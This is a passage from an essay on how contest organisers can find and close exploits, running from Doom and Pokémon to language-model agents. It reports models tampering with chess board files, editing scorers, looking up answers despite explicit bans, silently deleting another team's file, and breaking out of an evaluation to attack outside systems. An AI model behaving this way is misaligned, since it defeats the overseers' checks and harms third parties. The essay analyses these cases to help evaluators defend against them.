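- 2 points for a report that lets the staff start debugging
- 1 to 3 points for narrowing down the cause
- 1 point for a simple fix, and up to about 5 for a large one

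A team could earn credit for an exploit just by explaining it fully, which matters because people often see a gap before they have time to build anything that uses it. The scale also gave high credit for repairs, which is sensible when staff are short of time.

Prize money gives entrants a reason to keep a shortcut for the final instead of reporting it. If the shortcut raises the chance of winning a prize V by p, keeping it secret is worth about pV. With the $500 first prize of the 2017 Doom contest and an invented p of 0.4, the reward for reporting it would have to exceed $200, or a higher amount if the entrant also cares about the prestige of winning. It is probably cheaper to recruit testers who aren't competing, such as students and former entrants.

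### Simulating the old and new rules

Organisers can also have programs play under both sets of rules and compare the results. *An Empirical Analysis of the Validity of Competitive Pokémon Rule Sets* (Fluty, Flores and colleagues, 2024) did this for a rule that players had written. In Pokémon, two players battle with teams of creatures that each know up to four moves. Smogon, a community that runs tournaments, bans one-hit-knockout moves, which work about 30 per cent of the time at best but defeat any opponent they hit. The general opinion on Smogon's forums is that the ban keeps strong players from losing to bad luck.

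Fluty and colleagues set up two teams of three Pokémon and gave the banned moves to neither team, one team or both. Two Pokémon on each team could learn a banned move, which replaced one of their ordinary moves. A tree search chose every action by simulating 100,000 possible continuations of up to 25 turns. The researchers ran 500 battles in each of the four conditions.

| Who had the banned moves | Team 1 wins | Average turns | Knockouts from these moves, per battle |
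|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5% | 52.8 | 0 |
| Team 1 | 41.9% | 42.4 | 0.59 |
| Team 2 | 49.6% | 49.4 | 0.10 |
| Both | 60.6% | 41.0 | 0.65 |

The moves seem to help Team 1 a little, by 4.4 percentage points. Fluty and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found a competitive use for the moves, but the difference could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference between two win rates p₁ and p₂, with n battles each, is

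√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

which is about 3.1 points here. For a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting a real difference of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 1,900 battles per condition.

Team 2 clearly did worse with the banned moves, losing 12.1 points. Fluty and colleagues suspect this is mainly because its Snorlax gave up Self-Destruct, which can knock out one of Team 1's Pokémon in a single hit. A good player with a free choice would have kept Self-Destruct, so this result shows the effect of a bad swap and is weak evidence of what would happen if Smogon lifted the ban.

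Fluty and colleagues find no strong justification for the ban, but they call the study limited and recommend testing more cases. For example, standard battles have six Pokémon on each side, and players don't know the other team in advance, whereas the search had that information. The study also doesn't test the community's main worry, because both sides played equally well. A more direct test would give one side a much weaker search and count how often that side wins with and without the banned moves.

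Comparing one agent with and without the crouch would also have tested the Doom organisers' fixes, if they had done it under both the old and the new rules. Let S(x, r) be the agent's score in version x under rules r. The value of the shortcut is then

V(r) = S(crouching, r) − S(standing, r).

A fix works if V is much smaller under the new rules. Testing the respawn delay separately from the ban would have shown whether the delay alone makes crouching more valuable, as the estimate from the 2016 death rates suggests.

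Such a test measures a shortcut the organiser already knows about. Finding new ones requires a search that designs entries as well as playing them, as Lenat's Eurisko did. That program had used 1,300 hours of computing by the time he wrote about it, which few organisers could have obtained in 1981.

Some contests now have agents adjust game rules, and IEEE CoG lists two for 2026. In the balance track of the VGC AI Competition, which is based on Pokémon, agents change the creatures' attributes and the game's mechanics to meet preset balance goals. The Tabletop Games Balancing Competition requires a single algorithm that can balance several games.

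An organiser who uses such an agent has to express the goal as something measurable, and the measure can have gaps too. If the goal is for every Pokémon to win equally often, an agent could meet it by making them all identical. People should still play the adjusted game before anyone adopts it.

### Rehearsals with the real entries

Simulations leave out the entrants, who may try things no organiser thought of. The 1981 Traveller tournament had no practice rounds, so the organisers probably first saw Eurisko's fleet when it was already winning.

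Most teams skipped the warm-ups before the 2016 Doom contest, so neither the organisers nor the entrants could tell how many agents to expect or how good they would be. For 2017, Wydmuch and colleagues made an elimination round compulsory, and only teams that entered a sufficiently competent agent could play in the final.

A compulsory rehearsal round gives organisers real agents to examine, but an entrant with a secret trick can switch it off for that round. To help detect this, organisers can ask for a list of everything that changed between the rehearsal and final versions, and run both against the same opponents. If a small change produces a large jump in score or survival, they know which change to examine. They could also use the rehearsal version in the final and allow only repairs, though entrants would then lose weeks of training time.

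The rehearsal should use the same set-up as the final so that it catches faults like the shifted starting position that trapped agents in 2018. What agents learn in the rehearsal shouldn't carry over to the final by accident. AIST clears what bots learned during testing before its tournament starts.

Wydmuch and colleagues wanted later contests to accept submissions daily, test them automatically and give immediate feedback. This would catch broken programs early, but it would also let entrants try possible exploits every day, so organisers should read the daily results carefully too.

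### Changing the rules during a contest

Before a contest starts, nobody knows exactly whom a rule change will help, but everyone knows once there are results. AIST addresses this by requiring unanimous consent, which it seeks through a survey.

This protects entrants from organisers who might favour someone, and it works well for changes that hurt nobody, such as clarifying a deadline. But agreement becomes less likely as the field grows, even when nobody has a shortcut to protect. If each of 16 competitors has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that all agree is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent.

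It is better to get consent to emergency changes at registration, when few entrants know what they would lose. Organisers can state in the rules who may make such a change, on what grounds, and how long entrants will have to adapt. Organisers should immediately correct their own mistakes, such as running the wrong program, because no entrant has a fair claim to benefit from them.

If organisers leave a gap in the rules open until the next edition and a shortcut dominates the contest, researchers may learn nothing from it for a year. Organisers who can't wait should stop the contest, publish the new rule, and let everyone resubmit. A week was too short for this in the Traveller tournament, where the new rules affected the design of every ship, but entrants would need much less notice of a rule that only disables one button.

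### What to measure afterwards

After the contest, the organisers should check whether the targeted behaviour has gone, whether agents have improved at the intended skill, and whether any new extreme values have appeared. The first check was trivial for the crouching ban, which removed the behaviour completely. It was more informative for the respawn delay, because deaths per minute alive on Track 1 did not fall.

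The second check needs measurements from before the rule change, but the Doom organisers had none for shooting accuracy. They could have obtained some by rerunning the 2016 agents under the old rules with the new measuring software.

For the third, the 2017 statistics contain several odd values besides Marvin's armour. On Track 1, DoomNet picked up 873 items of ammunition, while no other agent picked up more than 239. YanShi moved at an average of 9.7 km/h, little more than half the speed of the next slowest agent. But DoomNet finished seventh and YanShi sixth, and both died about as often as most of the others. Neither value looks like the result of a successful shortcut, although recordings might show what caused them.

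### Old winners as a fixed reference

An old entry helps with these comparisons because its program stays the same while the rules and opponents change. F1 and IntelAct served this purpose in the 2017 Doom contest, where F1 came fifth on Track 1 and IntelAct came third on Track 2.

| Per match | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, frags | 50.8 | 16.4 |
| F1, deaths | 37.5 | 29.0 |
| IntelAct, frags | 21.3 | 22.1 |
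| IntelAct, deaths | 6.9 | 24.7 |

Several new agents beat the old winners under the 2017 rules. This is better evidence of progress than the difference between the 2016 and 2017 frag totals, because the old winners faced the same rules, maps and matches as the new agents.

The results don't show how much better the new agents were in general, since teams could train against the old winners. YanShi even reused the winners' code, F1's on Track 1 and IntelAct's on Track 2. On Track 1 it made 37 per cent more kills than F1 but finished six frags behind, because it killed itself 88 times and F1 only 15. The old winners had also trained for a contest in which dying carried almost no penalty, which put them at a disadvantage under the new rules.

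The change in an old winner's score is even harder to interpret. F1's frags per match fell by two thirds. By the respawn formula, the ten-second delay alone would have lowered them from 50.8 to about 31.3, a little more than half of the drop. Stronger opponents and other changes would account for the rest. IntelAct's frags hardly changed, although it faced the same delay and died more than three times as often. The new maps on its track were much smaller, so it met more opponents to shoot at. Its steady frag count therefore doesn't show that the new rules had no effect.

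To separate these causes, the organisers could have run all the 2016 agents against each other under the 2017 rules, on the old maps. Any change in the scores would then have come from the rules or from chance. The organisers could also have kept one old agent private so nobody could train against it.

Neither F1 nor IntelAct crouched, so their results can't show what the ban on crouching achieved. The 2016 version of Arnold would have been a much better reference. On Track 1 in 2016, opponents killed it about a quarter as often as they killed F1. If the organisers had entered both agents in 2017 with crouching disabled, and opponents had killed them about equally often, crouching would probably have explained most of the 2016 difference. If Arnold had trained while crouching, the test would have been slightly unfair to it, because it would have seen the game from an unfamiliar height.

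## When the agent itself looks for gaps in the test

Arnold could use only the buttons that Doom gives a player, and a person probably wrote its shortcut. An agent built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can write code) may be able to reach the scoring program or the computer that runs the test, if its developers let it read files and run commands. It can also find and use a gap there without being told to look.

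### A move that crashed the opponents

Contest organisers met both problems long before language models. In 1997 a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes one entry, a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which makes random changes to a program and keeps the versions that win most.

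The network's output format happened to allow moves extremely far from the other stones, and the network evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. The opponents enlarged their stored board to include the distant stone, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

A program that stores every square needs about n² cells to include a stone n squares away in both directions. That is 100 million cells at a distance of 10,000 and a trillion at a distance of a million. Rivals could have protected themselves by storing only the occupied squares, which takes two numbers per stone, but this would not have made them better at tic-tac-toe.

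The organisers could have better closed this gap by limiting how far a move can be from existing stones. With a limit of 20 squares, for example, the board would be at most about 2,000 squares wide after 100 moves, or four million cells. This would barely affect honest players, since a stone farther than that from all the others is rarely useful. Cancelling games in which a program crashed wouldn't have closed the gap, because a losing program could then crash on purpose.

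A person chose the output format, but the program's way of using it came from the search. The Doom organisers could have asked Arnold's developers why the agent crouched, but the developer of an evolved program may be as surprised by its behaviour as everyone else.

### Chess against an unbeatable engine

In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the study's revised figures. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted similar tampering in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

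These rates come from a game in which only tampering could change the score. A model that defended well for 60 moves got the same result as one that lost in ten.

Suppose an agent wins a share p of its games honestly. Tampering works with probability q, and the organiser notices it with probability d and records a loss. Tampering then brings more wins than honest play if

q(1 − d) > p.

When the agent has almost no chance of winning honestly (p near zero), any tampering that sometimes works and sometimes escapes notice raises its expected score. If the agent can win half its games honestly and tampering always works, tampering lowers the expected score only if the organiser notices more than half of the attempts. A model needn't calculate how tampering affects its expected score, but the difference between these cases suggests that Palisade's figures are a poor guide to how often the same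 models would tamper with a game they could win.

That August, o3 also played chess in the public exhibition that opened Kaggle Game Arena, as one of the eight models announced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that a harness connects each model to the game and enforces the rules. If a harness accepts only a move and checks it before updating the board, the model has no board file to edit and can do nothing worse inside the game than propose an illegal move.

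The organiser still has to decide what happens after an illegal move. Asking for another move keeps the game going, but lets a model with little knowledge of the rules find a legal move by trial and error. Recording a loss tests that knowledge more strictly, but a model can then lose a game it was winning because of one slip. Either rule is easy to apply automatically, unlike a general rule against tampering.

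### Models that write their own bots

A harness of this kind isn't enough when the contest is about writing programs. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models wrote and revised bots for six games, including Halite. In each round, a model had up to 30 turns to edit its bot. The bots then played each other, and the organisers' software copied the logs into both models' files before the next round. Every pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments.

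A bot in CodeClash is ordinary code, so all its behaviour is in a sense hardcoded, but a model writes that code. This complicates the Doom organisers' distinction between a scripted crouch and a learned one. A model might read the logs, notice that its rivals can't aim down and add a line that holds down the crouch key. This would arguably be an achievement by the organisers' standard, since no person had the idea. The line would still be easy to copy, so it would need the same remedy.

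Yang and colleagues normally hid each model's code from its opponent. In one experiment with Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer's memory, they let three models read their opponent's code from the previous round.

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
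| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read its rival's code most often did slightly worse, and the one that read it least often improved. Reading the code therefore seems to have helped these models little, though newer models may make better use of it.

Letting an agent change a rival's code would be much more serious. In CodeClash a model wins the round if its opponent makes an invalid submission, so breaking the opponent's bot would win the round, much as in the tic-tac-toe tournament. The copies that Yang and colleagues handed out were read-only. An organiser who relaxes one restriction as an experiment should check such details first.

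Organisers can read every line of such a bot, which is an advantage over a trained network, but there is a lot of code to read. The model o3 changed about 51 lines per round, the fewest of the eight models, while several others usually changed more than 400. Even at o3's rate, the main experiment would have produced about 2.6 million changed lines. AIST can ask a person to look at a suspicious StarCraft bot, but reviewers of CodeClash would need software to pick out what to read.

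### How often current models cheat

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks rather than in games. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists what the company counts as cheating:

- tampering with the scorer
- reaching a goal in a way that undermines it
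- crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross

In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. A scorer that checked only the amount of free space would have passed the agent.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
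| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, close to Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario, while Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. Small differences between scores mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8.

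The order of the models is informative, but the percentages are specific to this test. Britain's AISI found a much narrower range in its cybersecurity tests, where a model searches for a hidden piece of text called a flag. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each of five models. AISI counted any shortcut that was banned by the rules or outside the scope of the task.

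*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models on Cybench, another set of flag-finding exercises, and found far higher rates of cheating than AISI did. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.1 per cent in AISI's tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 43.5 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs.

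Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference from those audits partly to their counting failed attempts and more types of behaviour. They also didn't tell the models not to cheat in the first part of the experiment, whereas other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged some cheating. An organiser comparing published rates should therefore check what counted as cheating and what the agents were told.

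### Has an agent broken a rule if nobody stated one?

A model that edits the board after being told to win has arguably followed its instructions. Ward writes of the chess study that "nothing malfunctioned". The Doom organisers treated Arnold similarly when they let its 2016 result stand and changed the rules for the following year.

Kouremetis and colleagues tested whether models still cheat when the rules forbid it. They had each of 22 models attempt 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. In the first set, they did not mention cheating. In the second, they told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer elsewhere. In the third, they listed the forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

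The table shows how many of 23 tasks a model tried to cheat on, followed by how many it solved honestly. The last row gives both as percentages of all tasks.

| Model | No rule: cheating / honest | Ban: cheating / honest | Ban with threat: cheating / honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 / 8 | 2 / 20 | 0 / 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 / 2 | 7 / 9 | 2 / 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 / 15 | 2 / 17 | 1 / 16 |
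| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 / 7 | 16 / 3 | 0 / 9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 4 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| All models | 33.0% / 26.1% | 18.6% / 36.0% | 8.5% / 34.4% |

The results largely support the objection. The strictest instructions eliminated about three quarters of the attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 stopped completely. Its earlier behaviour is hard to call defiance, since one paragraph was enough to end it. The models also solved more tasks honestly under a ban, so some of them had been looking up answers they could have worked out.

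But the objection doesn't apply to the attempts that remained. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating after the researchers had listed the forbidden actions and warned the models that they would fail for using them. Some models mentioned the ban in their reasoning and then broke it. AISI's models also took banned shortcuts, and they described this as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it afterwards.

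The ban worked better for some models than for others. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on more than twice as many tasks under the plain ban as without it. In a shorter version of the paper, also called *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) writes that a prompt increased cheating in four models. The full paper's table of attempts shows a rise above the starting level only for Gemini 3 Flash, so the claim about the other three presumably rests on a different comparison. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so chance could easily account for a difference of a few tasks.

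The experiment doesn't show which part of the strictest instructions worked. The list of forbidden actions may have made the rule clearer, or the threat of monitoring may have made the models more careful. The difference matters to an organiser because a clear rule should work even when nobody is watching, while a warning may work only as long as the agent believes it.

In a contest, the practical approach is to state the rule and judge agents by it. If the organiser forgot to state it, they can usually add it and rerun the model the same day instead of disqualifying it or letting a bad result stand. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting honest solutions separately from all passes. Without a rule, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two of them honestly.

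### Which earlier fixes still work

Removing permissions carries over best to agents that look for gaps in the test. Disabling the crouch button worked regardless of what an agent's developers intended, and denying an agent write access to the score file likewise prevents it from changing the score. Kouremetis and colleagues consider instructions a useful first layer but no substitute for such controls.

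Removing a permission also takes away its honest uses, as it did in Doom. AISI had given agents internet access in its cybersecurity tests because a real attacker would have it. Some agents used the access to act against real systems outside the test, and AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how the institute designs them. The tests will be safer, but they may show less of what an agent could do with more access.

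Hidden tests give narrower protection than hidden move data did in the fighting game. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data, and new tasks have no published solutions for an agent to find. But neither measure helps if the agent can open a file that contains the answers. Varying the levels or starting positions doesn't help either if the agent can edit the result, because it then doesn't need to play well.

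Reviewing recordings still works, and language models leave more to review than a Doom bot does. The record of a run contains the agent's commands and often some of its reasoning, so it may show how and why the agent cheated. NIST describes a tool that searches old run records for cheating. People checked each successful case it reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

Reviewers are most likely to miss something in long records. Kouremetis and colleagues had a language model read every record in full and found that it overlooked signs of cheating in records of more than 100 messages. Their average record had about 111. They therefore added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Another reason to want these checks is that the reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 being tested.

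A dataset from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contains 103 examples of models trying to get round a task's constraints without being prompted to. It also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without a manual check. METR expects about 6 per cent of those labels to be wrong, which would mean that roughly 490 runs were wrongly presumed harmless, several times the number of known examples.

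Reviewing matches afterwards was enough for Doom, where a cheating bot could only spoil a match. An agent with network access can do damage before anyone reads the record, so AISI now monitors its tests as they run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns agents that left an OpenAI evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

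Score penalties work poorly against an agent that can change its own score, because it can also undo any deduction. A respawn delay worked as a penalty for dying because the game engine imposed it and no agent could switch it off. When the agent can change its score, the penalty has to come from outside the scoring system, for example from a reviewer who voids the run, and its deterrent effect is limited by the reviewer's chance of noticing.

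Asking entrants to declare their scripts is also less useful, because developers can list the rules that people wrote but not what a model will come up with during the contest. AISI's results suggest that asking the model instead doesn't solve this problem.

Publishing the recordings may even make the problem worse. The Doom organisers' videos let any entrant copy the crouch, but a person still had to watch them and write the code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy cheating from each other's work, using more than 20,000 agents based on six models. In the first round, when there was no earlier work to look at, 33 per cent of agents cheated after learning that any work passing the visible tests would count. The figure was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

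Marking the cheat as rejected did not help much, since most agents copied it anyway. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 per cent still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on new problems, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work.

Vaid's agents were working together, and rivals may treat each other's solutions differently. But CodeClash copies the logs of every round into both models' files, so an exploit in the logs would reach the opponent before the next round. An organiser who finds one should remove it from the shared logs, and close the gap before giving the details to anyone whose agent is still competing.
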